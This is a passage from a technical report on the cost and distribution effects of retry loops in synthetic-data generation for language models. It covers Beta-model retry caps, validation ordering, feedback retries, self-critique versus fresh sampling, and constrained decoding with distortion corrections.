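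The share still failing after K attempts is the product of each round's failure chance, (β + j) / (α + β + j), for j = 0 to K − 1. For large K this product shrinks roughly as K^(−α), which is the power law from the previous section with b = α.

Take α = β = 0.5, which puts most items close to 0 or close to 1.

| Attempts so far | Share still failing | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Attempts per accepted example so far |
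|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5.6% | 0.5% | 11.9 |

The first attempt solves half of the items. The next nine solve about a third of all items, and the 90 after that solve about an eighth.

For any α of 1 or less, the expected number of attempts without a cap is infinite, even though every item has a positive p and would eventually pass. A few items with tiny pass probabilities are enough to cause this, so an uncapped loop has no stable cost per example. *More Bang for the Buck* shows that when α is below 1 and items are solved one after another, the number solved grows only as the budget to the power α. With α = 0.5, four times the budget solves twice as many items.

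### When to stop retrying

The formula for the next attempt gives a stopping rule. Let V be the largest number of attempts that one more accepted example is worth to the team. After K failures, the pipeline can expect to spend (α + β + K)/α attempts per success at the current rate, so another attempt is worthwhile as long as

K ≤ αV − α − β

With α = β = 0.5 and V = 50, the limit is 24 failures, so the cap should be 25 attempts. Looking one attempt ahead is enough because each failure lowers the chance of success, so if the next attempt isn't worth making, no later one will be.

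The rule assigns the same value, V, to every accepted example. An example that passes on attempt 25 probably comes from an underrepresented kind of item, so a team that cares about coverage has reason to increase V with the number of failures.

The cost of new items is a second reason to retry, since someone or something usually has to write the question, collect the source document or build the software environment first. Suppose setting up an item costs as much as 10 attempts, and α and β are still 0.5. With K = 1, an accepted example costs as much as (10 + 1)/0.5 = 22 attempts. The cost falls to 16.5 at K = 5 and reaches its minimum of about 16.4 at K = 8, then rises. Retrying lowers the average cost as long as the next attempt's cost per success is below the current average. Here the eighth attempt costs 16 per success and the ninth 18. A cap anywhere from 5 to 12 would cost at most about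 2% more than the best one.

A pipeline can estimate α and β from its own log. The simplest method, also from *More Bang for the Buck*, is to divide the number of items still failing after each round by the number accepted in the next. Under the Beta model this ratio is (α + β + K)/α, which is linear in K with slope 1/α. With α = β = 0.5, the ratio is 2, 4, 6 and 8 for K = 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the three-kind example it would instead level off at 50, because no item has p below 0.02. If some items can never pass, the ratio will curve upwards, because those items remain in the failure count but are never accepted.

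For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of 164 Python problems, this method gave α = 0.34, so halving the share of problems still failing takes nearly eight times as many attempts. The method becomes noisy once few problems are left, so the fit stopped at round 15.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes and attempts most likely. This works even if items have had different numbers of attempts, so it suits a loop that stops at the first success. An item accepted on attempt k contributes to the likelihood the probability of k − 1 failures followed by a success, and a discarded item contributes the probability of K failures. The fit assumes that attempts are independent, which is false when retries use feedback, and that every p lies strictly between 0 and 1, which is false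 for items with a misprinted answer key.

### Measured curves

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of repeated sampling, drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem from models that are now old, and counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, where the limit was 250 attempts per issue, an agent using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The additional attempts cut the share of unsolved issues by slightly less than half, from 84.1% to 44%.

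These results measured what a model can solve, but they also imply how many attempts each accepted example takes. A single attempt at each issue yields one solved issue per 6.3 attempts. With a cap of 250 attempts, 44% of issues stay unsolved, and these failures alone use an average of 110 attempts per issue on the list. That comes to at least 196 attempts per solved issue, even if the loop stops at each success. The most extreme case was Gemma-2B, a very small model, on competitive programming problems. It solved 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, so the number of attempts per solved problem rises from about 5,000 to more than 130,000. The Pythia models solved none of those problems in 10,000 samples each, so no practical cap would have produced data from them.

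Brown and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the share of problems solved as a power law in the number of samples. They didn't explain why this relationship would hold, and it didn't fit some of their curves. Schaeffer and colleagues later traced the power law to items with pass probabilities near zero, and *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives it from Beta-distributed failure probabilities. For the Pythia models on mathematics problems, however, a Beta-like distribution between 0 and 1 fitted the pass rates poorly, because the highest single-attempt pass rate was often only 0.01 or 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues added a scale parameter to allow for this, but Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, later found that it did not improve predictions.

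Kazdan and colleagues give several reasons why fitting a straight line to the first few points on logarithmic axes, without modelling the distribution, is misleading. The points come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some points are far noisier than others. Power laws also hold only for large numbers of attempts. If the failing share is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly, the early points follow the first term, while the second determines the failing share at high caps. In a retry loop, a line fitted to the first five attempts would therefore tend to overestimate the yield from the next fifty.

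The exponent can also change with training. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which some inputs are inherently noisier than others. In this model, more training data makes the failing share fall faster with the number of attempts, up to a limit set by that noise. Compute is therefore better used for training before the limit and for extra attempts after it. If large generators behave the same way, a pipeline that switches to a better generator should refit α and β instead of keeping its old cap.

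### The price of an attempt

Attempts don't all cost the same. Let S be the average cost of an attempt that passes and F the average cost of one that fails, each including its validation. There are (1 − p)/p failures for every success, again regardless of the cap, so an accepted example costs

S + F × (1 − p)/p

Failed attempts are often longer than successful ones, for example when a model keeps repeating itself until it reaches its output limit. If a failure costs three times as much as a success, an easy item in the running example costs 1.75 times as much as a successful attempt, a medium item 8 times and a hard item 148 times. With equal costs, these figures were 1.25, 3.3 and 50. The average over the whole mix at K = 5 rises from 2.4 to 5.2. Multiplying the number of attempts by the length of an accepted example therefore underestimates the cost.

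A limit on length, time or money caps F, the cost of a failed attempt. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) collected records of a coding agent fixing bugs and stopped each run after 75 steps or $2. The agent succeeded in 6,457 of 17,906 runs (36%), so there were 1.8 failed runs per success, which added at most about $3.55 to the cost of each success. Such a limit also lowers p, the probability that an attempt is accepted, for any item that needs a long solution.

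Running attempts in parallel saves time but wastes the attempts that a sequential loop would have skipped. If all K attempts start at once, each accepted example takes K/φ_K attempts for items of one kind. At K = 5, an easy item then needs 5 attempts instead of 1.25, and the average over the running example is 5.8 instead of 2.4. Parallel runs offset part of the waste by using less computation per attempt, because a server can process a shared prompt once and generate many responses together.

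A weaker generator can reduce the cost per accepted example even though it lowers p. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues compared five attempts per issue by DeepSeek's model, at $0.0072 per attempt, with one attempt by GPT-4o, at $0.13, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $0.17. DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues, GPT-4o 24% and Claude 26.7%. The cost per solved issue was therefore about $0.12 for DeepSeek's model, $0.54 for GPT-4o and $0.64 for Claude.

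A pipeline can also start with a cheap generator and send only the failures to an expensive one. Cheng and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model try each patient record first. They called a 70-billion-parameter model, once per record, only for records with unusual combinations of facts that still failed after three attempts. This cut spending on the large model by a factor of about 11. Switching saves money once the small model's cost per success exceeds the large model's on the same remaining items. The large model's average pass rate overstates how well it will do on those items, because items that one model fails on tend to be harder for other models too.

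### Validation and filters in sequence

Validating text in a fixed format costs almost nothing compared with generating it, but for other data validation can be most of the cost. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, report that running one candidate program on a standard machine-learning task takes nearly 200 seconds, because the program has to train a model. At p = 0.02, that would be almost three hours of execution per success. They cut the average to under 15 seconds by generating tasks with only 50 to 200 data points each. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), which turns GitHub pull requests into coding tasks, needed about 67 minutes per task, mostly to build and test the software. Of the tasks that reached a working build, 39% passed the final quality checks. If 67 minutes is the average over all tasks that reached a working build,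 each accepted task took nearly three hours.

Most pipelines apply several checks in a row. If q₁ is the share of candidates that pass the first check, q₂ the share of those that pass the second, and so on, then the candidate pass rate is the product of all of them. Five checks that each pass 90% let through 59%. The expected validation cost per candidate is

v₁ + q₁v₂ + q₁q₂v₃ + …

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the costs of the checks, because only candidates that pass one check go on to the next.

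The best order for checks depends on how many candidates each one rejects as well as what it costs, so the usual advice to run cheap checks first can be wrong. If two independent checks cost v₁ and v₂ per candidate and pass fractions q₁ and q₂ of candidates, running check 1 first costs less when v₁ + q₁v₂ < v₂ + q₂v₁. This rearranges to v₁/(1 − q₁) < v₂/(1 − q₂), so the checks should run in order of cost per rejected candidate, lowest first. Suppose unit tests cost 1 per candidate and reject half, while a judging model costs 0.5 and rejects a tenth. The tests cost 2 per rejection and the judge costs 5. Running the tests first costs 1.25 per candidate on average, and running the judge first costs 1.4.

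A single time-consuming check can sometimes be split in the same way. In *PerfCodeBench*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how fast model-written programs run, which takes repeated timing. They timed every program once and repeated the measurement only for correct programs that looked promising.

The largest savings come from rejecting an item before the most compute-intensive part of its generation. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes tool-use tasks, then records an agent carrying them out. In its run for Python-style tool calls, a judging model reviewed 32,009 tasks and kept 10,509. The agent completed 8,020 of these, and a judge accepted 6,265 of the completed recordings. Accepted recordings contain about 27 tool calls on average, each with a response simulated by a model, so rejecting two thirds of the tasks in advance avoided many model calls.

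Pass rates for separate checks also show where a better generator or a looser rule would help most. *DesignOrbit* (2026) trains a model to make videos in which a camera circles a building, and accepted 13.9% of about 2,160 synthetic training clips. Software could reconstruct the full camera path in 74.3% of clips. Of these, 83.7% kept a steady distance from the building and 92.4% moved steadily in one direction, but only 18.7% passed all checks, including a camera path of at least 351 degrees. Perfecting distance and direction would have raised the yield only slightly, since most clips that passed both checks must have failed to complete the circle. In the next stage, nearly all reconstructed clips passed the distance and direction checks, yet the overall pass rate fell to 9.6%.

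A limit on validation time also filters examples. Yang and colleagues inserted bugs into working software and discarded any bug that made the tests run for more than two minutes. The limit kept validation costs manageable, but it also removed bugs that make a program hang or slow down badly.

### Reported yields

Published yields range from under 10% to over 90%, mostly because pipelines count different things. For example, *ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generated short Python programs with inputs to train a model to predict what code does. It discarded programs that crashed, ran too long or printed too much, and then those that were too easy. *BugGen* (2025), which plants bugs in hardware designs, allows two retries.

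| Pipeline | Output | Accepted | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Bugs in Python software | 50,137 of 100,074 candidates (50.1%) | At least one test that used to pass now fails |
| *Simulate to Generalize* | Recordings of tool use, Python format | 6,265 of 32,009 tasks (19.6%) | A judge accepts the task, the agent reports that it has finished, and a judge accepts the recording |
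| Tang and colleagues | Questions about running code | 119,358 of 479,458 instances (24.9%) | The program runs cleanly, and a 7B model predicts the result correctly at most 3 times in 10 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Machine-learning tasks | 912 of 1,200 tasks (76.0%) | The data script runs within five attempts, the scoring script within three, and the scores pass a sanity check |
| *BugGen* | Bugs in hardware designs | 94.2% within three attempts, 56.4% on the first | The bug is new, valid code, and detected by the tests |

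The 24.9% for Tang and colleagues is low by design. 82% of their instances ran cleanly, and the difficulty filter then removed most of those. The filter also took a lot of compute, with ten model runs for each of 393,000 instances, or 33 runs per instance kept. Because it sets no lower limit on the model's success rate, it keeps instances that the model got wrong all ten times, some of which the model may be unable to solve.

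In Zhou and colleagues' pipeline, 81 tasks failed the first stage, 13 the second and 194 the final sanity check. Unlimited retries in the first two stages could have saved at most 94 of these 288 tasks, and some of those would then have failed the sanity check.

An average yield across methods can hide large differences in cost and value. Yang and colleagues made bugs in several ways. Asking a model to insert a bug into a function cost 0.38 cents per candidate and worked 56% of the time, or 0.7 cents per accepted bug. Asking a model to undo a past improvement to the software cost 5.53 cents per candidate and worked 33.8% of the time, or 16 cents per accepted bug. But the cheaper bugs made worse training data. With equal numbers of training examples, a small model trained on fixes for the cheaper bugs solved 5.7% of the issues in a standard test, compared with 9.2% for one trained on fixes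 for the more expensive bugs.

A yield is also of little use for estimating cost without the number of attempts. *FinToolSyn* (2026), which generates conversations about financial data, reports discarding under 10% of its samples after retries. The most common cause was a made-up stock identifier that the model failed to correct. The second was a valid request that returned no data, such as one for a financial report on a day when none was published. Repeating that request adds attempts without raising the yield.

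Two of the published figures don't fit the formulas in this section, which assume independent retries. Under that assumption, the share of items that fail three times is at least the cube of the share that fail once, and larger if items differ in difficulty. In *BugGen*, 43.6% of first attempts failed, so at most 91.7% of items should have passed within three attempts, but 94.2% did. That gap is small enough to be due to chance.

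The other case is clearer. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* reports that its reference answers took an average of 2.3 rounds, with under 3% still failing after five. If attempts were independent, a failure rate that low would imply an average of at most 1.9 rounds. The deliberately flawed answers took an average of 3.1 rounds, with about 8% discarded, whereas independent attempts would have averaged at most 2.3. Later rounds must therefore have succeeded more often than earlier ones, as one would hope in a pipeline that revises a failed answer instead of starting again.

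## Retries with error feedback, and constraints applied during generation

If a pipeline gives the generator the reason a candidate failed, the next attempt can fix the fault instead of starting from scratch. The pipeline can also prevent some faults by blocking invalid text during generation. Both techniques raise the yield but can change the accepted data in ways that independent retries do not.

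### How feedback changes the pass probability

A feedback retry usually adds the failed candidate and the validator's complaint to the prompt, so the pass probability can change from one attempt to the next. Let p_k be the chance that attempt k passes, given that all earlier attempts at the item failed. Then

φ_K = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_K)

or 1 − ∏(1 − p_k) for short. With independent retries every p_k equals p, which gives the earlier formula.

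A medium item from the running example passes its first attempt with probability 0.3. Suppose feedback raises this to 0.5 on the second attempt and 0.6 on the third. The probability of acceptance within three attempts is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.86, compared with 0.66 for independent retries. The item takes 2.05 attempts on average, or 2.4 per accepted example, while independent retries take 3.3 per accepted example at any cap. With good feedback, raising the cap can therefore reduce the number of attempts per accepted example, which never happens with independent retries.

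The value of p_k depends on how the earlier attempts failed. In the train question from the first section, a candidate that ends with "2 hours 15 minutes" fails only on format, and a message asking for minutes will almost always fix it. A candidate that ends with 255 contains a real mistake, and a message that the answer is wrong does not show where the mistake is. Feedback can even make p_2 lower than p_1, because a generator with its own failed solution in the prompt may repeat the error. A fresh start would then be better.

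Feedback attempts also tend to cost more, because the generator has to process the failed candidate and the error feedback. If a feedback attempt costs c times as much as a fresh one, it is the better choice for the next attempt only if its pass probability is more than c times as high. With c = 1.5, that threshold is 0.45 for a medium item and only 0.03 for a hard one.

Feedback could also improve the mix of accepted data most by helping with hard items. Suppose it raises their pass probability from 0.02 to 0.2 after the first failure and makes no difference to easy and medium items. At K = 5, the acceptance rate for hard items rises from 10% to 60%, and their share of the accepted data rises from 1.1% to 6.6%.

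### Repaired examples can differ from first attempts

Independent retries preserve the relative odds of an item's valid outputs, but error feedback changes the prompt on each retry, so the accepted text comes from a mixture of distributions, one for each attempt. Attempt k supplies a share (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_(k−1)) × p_k / φ_K of an item's accepted examples.

In the earlier example, the generator solves an item by algebra 20% of the time and by trial and error 10% of the time, so two thirds of accepted solutions use algebra. Suppose the feedback message includes a hint to substitute the answer back into the question, and this raises trial and error to 40% on the second attempt while algebra stays at 20%. With K = 2, the item yields an algebra solution with probability 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.34 and a trial-and-error solution with probability 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.38. The algebra share of accepted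 solutions drops from 67% to 47%, although the validator treats both methods the same.

This effect is strongest for hard items, because most of their accepted examples are repairs. In the scenario above, where feedback lifts hard items to 0.2, about 97% of accepted hard examples come from a second or later attempt, compared with 20% of easy ones. If repaired text has a recognisable style, that style becomes a marker of difficulty. For example, a repaired clinical note might open with the temperature the previous draft got wrong, and a model trained on the notes could learn to associate such openings with rare patients. If the pipeline stores the attempt number with each accepted example, its developers can test for this by comparing first-attempt and repaired text from items of the same kind.

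### Feedback on rare patient records

Cheng and colleagues measured how much feedback helps with rare items. Their main test used ALARM, a standard causal model of intensive-care monitoring with 37 variables, so each text had to contain 37 values. The prompt listed every value as a numbered requirement and asked the model to write a checklist before the text. Software then extracted the values from the text. If any were wrong, the next prompt added a list of the mismatches, with the required and extracted values for each. The pipeline allowed ten attempts per record.

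They split the records into typical and atypical by how probable each was under the causal model. The table gives the acceptance rate for atypical records. The last column, which we added for this report, gives the highest rate that ten independent retries could achieve from the same first-attempt rate.

| Model | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 | Ten independent retries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
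| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

With Llama-3.1-70B, the acceptance of typical records rose from 0.82 to 0.99 over the same ten attempts. The share of records discarded fell from 34% to 4%, and the total variation distance from the intended mix fell from 0.18 to 0.02. Llama-3-8B also improved, with its distance falling from 0.38 to 0.08, but it still discarded 19% of records after ten attempts.

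These figures compare ten attempts with feedback to a single attempt, so they combine the effect of feedback with that of nine extra tries. An ablation that removed the whole iterative loop has the same problem. The last column of the table helps separate the two effects by estimating the acceptance rate for ten independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^10, where p is the first-attempt rate. This estimate assumes that all atypical records are equally difficult. If they differ, independent retries would accept fewer records than the formula gives.

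Both small models did clearly better than this limit, so feedback must have helped them. Independent retries alone could have produced the large models' figures at K = 10, but not all of their earlier ones. After three attempts, 0.55 of Llama-3.1-70B's atypical records had been accepted, when independent retries could have reached 0.45 at most. Feedback probably helped the large models mainly by getting records accepted sooner.

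Cheng and colleagues describe Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate of 0.58 as a plateau. But between the sixth and tenth attempts, the model still succeeded on about 8% of the remaining atypical records per attempt, compared with 5% on its first attempt, so more records would presumably have been accepted with a higher cap. The written checklist seems to matter a great deal for this model, since acceptance after ten attempts was only 0.35 without it.

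The size of the improvement in the overall mix depends on how common atypical records are, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for this. The overall acceptance rates in its results imply that 25% of records were atypical, but its discussion of costs gives 6% for the same benchmark. A share of 25% reproduces the reported distances for Llama-3.1-70B almost exactly. With 6%, the shift between typical and atypical records would have fallen from 0.05 to 0.006, so there would have been much less bias to remove.

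### Feedback can increase the bias

Cheng and colleagues also present a theorem that feedback retries never leave the accepted mix further from the target than a single attempt does, measured by χ² divergence. Its two main assumptions are that an item's pass probability never falls from one attempt to the next, and that the ratio φ_K/φ_1 is never larger for an easier item than for a harder one. The second assumption means that feedback must help hard items at least as much as easy ones, in relative terms.

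The theorem is false as stated. Suppose a dataset has two equally common types of item. A "steady" item passes with probability 0.5 on each attempt. A "fixable" item passes with probability 0.4 on the first attempt, but if it fails, the validator's error message specifies the exact change needed, so the second attempt always passes.

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Accepted within two | Share at K = 1 | Share at K = 2 |
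|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady item | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 55.6% | 42.9% |
| Fixable item | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 44.4% | 57.1% |

Both assumptions hold, since neither pass probability falls and the harder item gains more. Its acceptance grows by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the easier item. But χ² rises from 0.012 to 0.020, because the fixable item was slightly too rare and is now too common by a larger margin.

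The proof writes φ_K as φ_1 plus a gain from the later attempts, then treats the variance as unchanged by that gain. That would be true if every item gained the same amount, but here the gains are 0.25 and 0.6. An earlier step is also wrong, because larger relative gains for harder items do not imply larger absolute gains. In the running example, a second independent attempt nearly doubles a hard item's acceptance probability but adds only 0.02 to it, compared with 0.21 for a medium item.

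The theorem needs a further condition, which is that hard items must not overtake easy ones: φ_K must never fall as φ_1 rises. The argument from the section on the retry cap then applies, because the ratio of an item's weight after K attempts to its weight after one attempt never rises with φ_1. Neither χ² nor total variation can increase. (The paper derives its total variation claim from an inequality that only gives an upper limit on the distance, which would not be enough.)

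The fixable item overtakes the steady one when its second attempt passes with probability above 0.58, but χ² exceeds its starting value only when that probability is above about 0.90.

As in the running example, a second independent attempt would also reduce χ² for the two items here, from 0.012 to 0.006. Feedback therefore gives a higher yield than independent retries but a worse mix.

Typical records stayed ahead of atypical ones throughout Cheng and colleagues' experiments. One group is more likely to overtake another when a validator gives much more informative feedback on some kinds of failure than on others. For example, a schema check can identify the missing field, but an answer match can show only that the answer is wrong. Items that tend to fail on format would then be accepted almost every time, and items that tend to fail on content would be accepted less often, even if both started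 at the same acceptance rate.

The experiments also cannot confirm the assumption that pass probabilities never fall, although Cheng and colleagues say the experiments do confirm it. For Llama-3.1-70B, the pass rate among remaining atypical records rose from 18% on the first attempt to about 26% on the next two, then fell to about 16% in the last five. The fall could mean that the easier records had already left the loop or that feedback had become less useful for each record, and group averages are compatible with both explanations.

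### Self-criticism compared with fresh samples

Some pipelines have no informative validator and instead prompt the generator to find its own mistakes. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested whether this is a good use of tokens. It evaluated three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

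Two of the methods rewrite answers. Self-Refine has the model criticise its answer and write an improved one, here for three rounds. Reflexion has the model judge its answer and, if it judges the answer incorrect, reflect on what went wrong and try again. Mirzaei also ran a "forced" version of Reflexion that always does three rounds. The baseline draws as many fresh samples as fit in the same number of generated tokens and takes the most common answer.

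In 36 comparisons covering seven methods, no method did significantly better than fresh samples, and in ten the method did significantly worse. Only two of those ten differences remain significant after correcting for the 36 comparisons. However, Self-Refine and forced Reflexion did worse than fresh samples in all six combinations of model and benchmark, Self-Refine by 3.6 to 6.3 percentage points and forced Reflexion by 4.2 to 10.1.

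Self-Refine was as accurate as a single answer at temperature zero in five of the six combinations, and less accurate in the sixth. On MATH-500, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% both with one answer and after three rounds of criticism, which used nearly five times as many tokens. Using that many tokens for fresh samples would have given 73.0%.

In the unforced version of Reflexion, the smallest model marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never retried. A pipeline that uses its generator as the validator could also make only one attempt per item, even with a retry cap of ten, and this failure is easy to miss.

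These results do not show that feedback retries are a bad idea in general, because the models were small, the tasks were all mathematics, and no method received any outside signal about whether an answer was right. Mirzaei notes that self-criticism may work better for open-ended writing, where a draft can improve in many small ways. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues, which Mirzaei cites, found that many reported gains from self-correction came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. This is a leak in a benchmark, but a data pipeline with an answer key legitimately uses the answer to decide when to stop retrying.

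A validator would help revisions by supplying a real error message. It would also help fresh samples, because the loop would need only one correct answer among them rather than a majority. For a pipeline, the useful test would be to give half of the failed items a feedback retry and the other half fresh attempts at the same total cost, then compare acceptance by kind of item. The cost should include the tokens the generator reads. Mirzaei counted only the tokens written, which favours methods that reread earlier drafts.

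### Blocking invalid tokens

Constrained decoding prevents failures instead of repairing them. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step. A parser identifies the tokens that could still lead to valid output. The software masks all the others by setting their probability to zero, rescales the rest so that they sum to 1, and draws the next token from them. Masking works for rules that a program can check on unfinished text, such as a JSON schema or the grammar of a programming language, but it can't ensure that a diagnosis is plausible or a sum is right.

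Masking gives a yield of 100% for the rules it enforces, unless the output hits a length limit, but it does not produce the same distribution as rejection sampling. Suppose the generator starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 10% of continuations after A are valid, but all continuations after B are. With rejection sampling, the probability that an attempt starts with A and is valid is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability that it starts with B and is valid is 0.1. One attempt per item gives a yield of 19%, and 47% of accepted outputs start with A. Masking allows both A and B at the first step, since each can lead to valid output, and then forces whatever follows A to be valid. The yield is 100%, but 90% of outputs start with A.

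Let α_t be the total probability that the generator gives to valid tokens at step t. Rejection sampling divides the probability of every valid output by the pass probability p. Masking divides the probability of a valid output of n tokens by α_1 × α_2 × … × α_n, which depends on which tokens the output contains. In the example, rejection sampling multiplies the probability of every valid output by 5.3, while masking multiplies it by 10 for outputs that start with A and leaves it unchanged for those that start with B. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the resulting divergence a "projection tax", which grows with the number of steps at which valid tokens have little probability. In the paper's toy example, valid tokens never had more than 53% of the probability at any step, and they had almost none at the start.

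Low probability on valid tokens does not distort the output distribution when it affects every valid output equally. If a generator usually begins with a friendly sentence and the format requires an opening brace, the probability of a valid first token, α_1, is small, but it is the same for all valid outputs, so it cancels. The distortion comes from choices, such as whether to include an optional field, that lead to places where the generator would usually break the rules.

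*AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal as keeping the relative odds of any two valid outputs the same as in the original model. Independent retries already do this for each item, as long as the validator is consistent. When the format is strict, retries distort the mix of items but not the outputs for each item, while masking distorts the outputs but not the mix. Masking is better if the main risk is losing items with complicated formats. Retries are better if the dataset has to reflect how often the generator would choose each valid answer, as in simulated survey responses.

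Masking can also hide failures. If the generator would have refused a request, or lacks the information to fill in a field, the mask still forces it to write a well-formed record. A retry loop would reject the refusal and, after enough attempts, record the item as discarded. With masking, only a content check can catch the problem.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that when the constraint fits the task, masking helps a small model (Gemma-2-2B) more than a larger one (Qwen-2.5-32B). A likely reason is that larger models break the rules less often, so masking has fewer failures to prevent.

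### Correcting the distortion from masking

To match rejection sampling exactly, a constrained generator must multiply each token's probability by the chance that unconstrained generation from that point would end in a valid output. In the example, this chance is 0.1 after A and 1 after B, so the 90:10 split becomes 47:53. Masking in effect treats any chance above zero as 1. Computing the chance exactly would mean considering every possible continuation, so the methods below all estimate it.

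Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed the problem in a small experiment in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Under masking, 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the model often chose 0 as its first digit, after which the only valid string was 00000.

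Their algorithm, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes at each step. After each sample, it uses these records to lower its estimates of how likely the prefixes it has visited are to lead to valid output. Once it has generated 00000, for example, its estimate for a first digit of 0 falls close to zero, and it rarely starts with 0 again. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of samples grows. *TreeCoder* (2025) compares ASAp with two other methods that converge to the same distribution. One repeatedly edits complete outputs, and the other keeps a population of partial outputs, which uses more memory but runs well on parallel hardware.

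Convergence can be slow in practice. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 14 grammars for short formulas over four-bit numbers, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table shows the results averaged over the grammars.

| Method | KL divergence from the target | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 3.0 |
| ASAp, stopped after 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.6 |
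| Masking with a learned correction (logistic regression) | 0.038 | 2.5 |
| Masking with a learned correction (small neural network) | 0.035 | 3.6 |

With this budget, ASAp was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. On a full SQL grammar, it took about 84 minutes to produce one output, compared with 3.4 seconds for the unconstrained model, or as long as about 1,500 ordinary attempts. A plain retry loop would have been faster whenever more than about one in 1,500 unconstrained outputs was valid, and it would have had no distortion to correct.

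The learned correction is Özgü and colleagues' own method. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, label each as valid or invalid, and train a small model to predict this label from the parser's state and the next token. During generation, they multiply the probability of each token the mask allows by the model's prediction. With logistic regression as the model, the method came closer to the target than masking on three of four text-to-SQL queries and was further away on the fourth (0.375, against 0.251 for masking).

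The method needs a fair number of valid outputs among the 1,000, both to train the correction and to measure the distance from the target. If the generator almost never produces valid output, which is when a retry loop would be least practical, the method has little data to work with.

### Rejection sampling one token at a time

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies retries to individual tokens. Masking has to determine which tokens in the vocabulary are valid, and because vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, this is slow unless the rules have a convenient form. The paper's algorithm instead draws one token from the generator's own distribution and checks only that token. If the token is invalid, the algorithm removes it from the distribution and draws again. The accepted token has exactly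 the same distribution as under masking, and the algorithm typically checks only two or three tokens per step. On a pattern-matching task, it took 0.13 seconds per output, compared with 6.9 seconds for full masking.

On its own, this reproduces masking's distortion along with its output. To correct it, the algorithm needs α, the total probability of valid tokens at the current step, which it hasn't computed. It therefore keeps drawing until it finds a second valid token, which may be the same as the first, and estimates α as

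(1 − removed) / (rejections + 1)

where "removed" is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first success, and "rejections" counts those from both rounds.

Suppose the only two tokens are a valid one with probability 0.4 and an invalid one with probability 0.6. The algorithm draws the valid token twice in a row with probability 0.16 and estimates 1. With probability 0.24 it draws the valid token, then the invalid one, then the valid one again, and estimates 1/2. With probability 0.6 it draws the invalid token first, after which only the valid one remains, and estimates 0.4/2 = 0.2. Single estimates can be far off, but their average is 0.16 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.4, which is the true value.

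The algorithm writes several outputs in parallel and multiplies each one's weight by its estimate at every step. From time to time it drops outputs with low weights and duplicates those with high weights, a technique called sequential Monte Carlo. In the A and B example, an output that starts with A soon reaches a step where α is 0.1, which cuts its weight to a tenth. The procedure restores the 47:53 ratio on average, but only approximately when there are few parallel outputs. Duplicates also share their opening text, so a pipeline that kept several of them for one item would get near-copies.

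Lipkin and colleagues compared the corrected method with masking and with a baseline that draws ten complete outputs and discards the invalid ones. The table gives accuracy for versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with five parallel outputs for the corrected method.

| Task | One output, no constraint | Masked distribution | Ten outputs, invalid ones discarded | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
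| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Pattern matching | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 99.0% |

For database queries, discarding invalid outputs did about as well as the corrected method in about half the time (2.8 seconds against 5.3). The model usually writes valid SQL, so constraints help little. For planning goals, where the model rarely succeeds unaided, the corrected method was more than twice as accurate and also faster.

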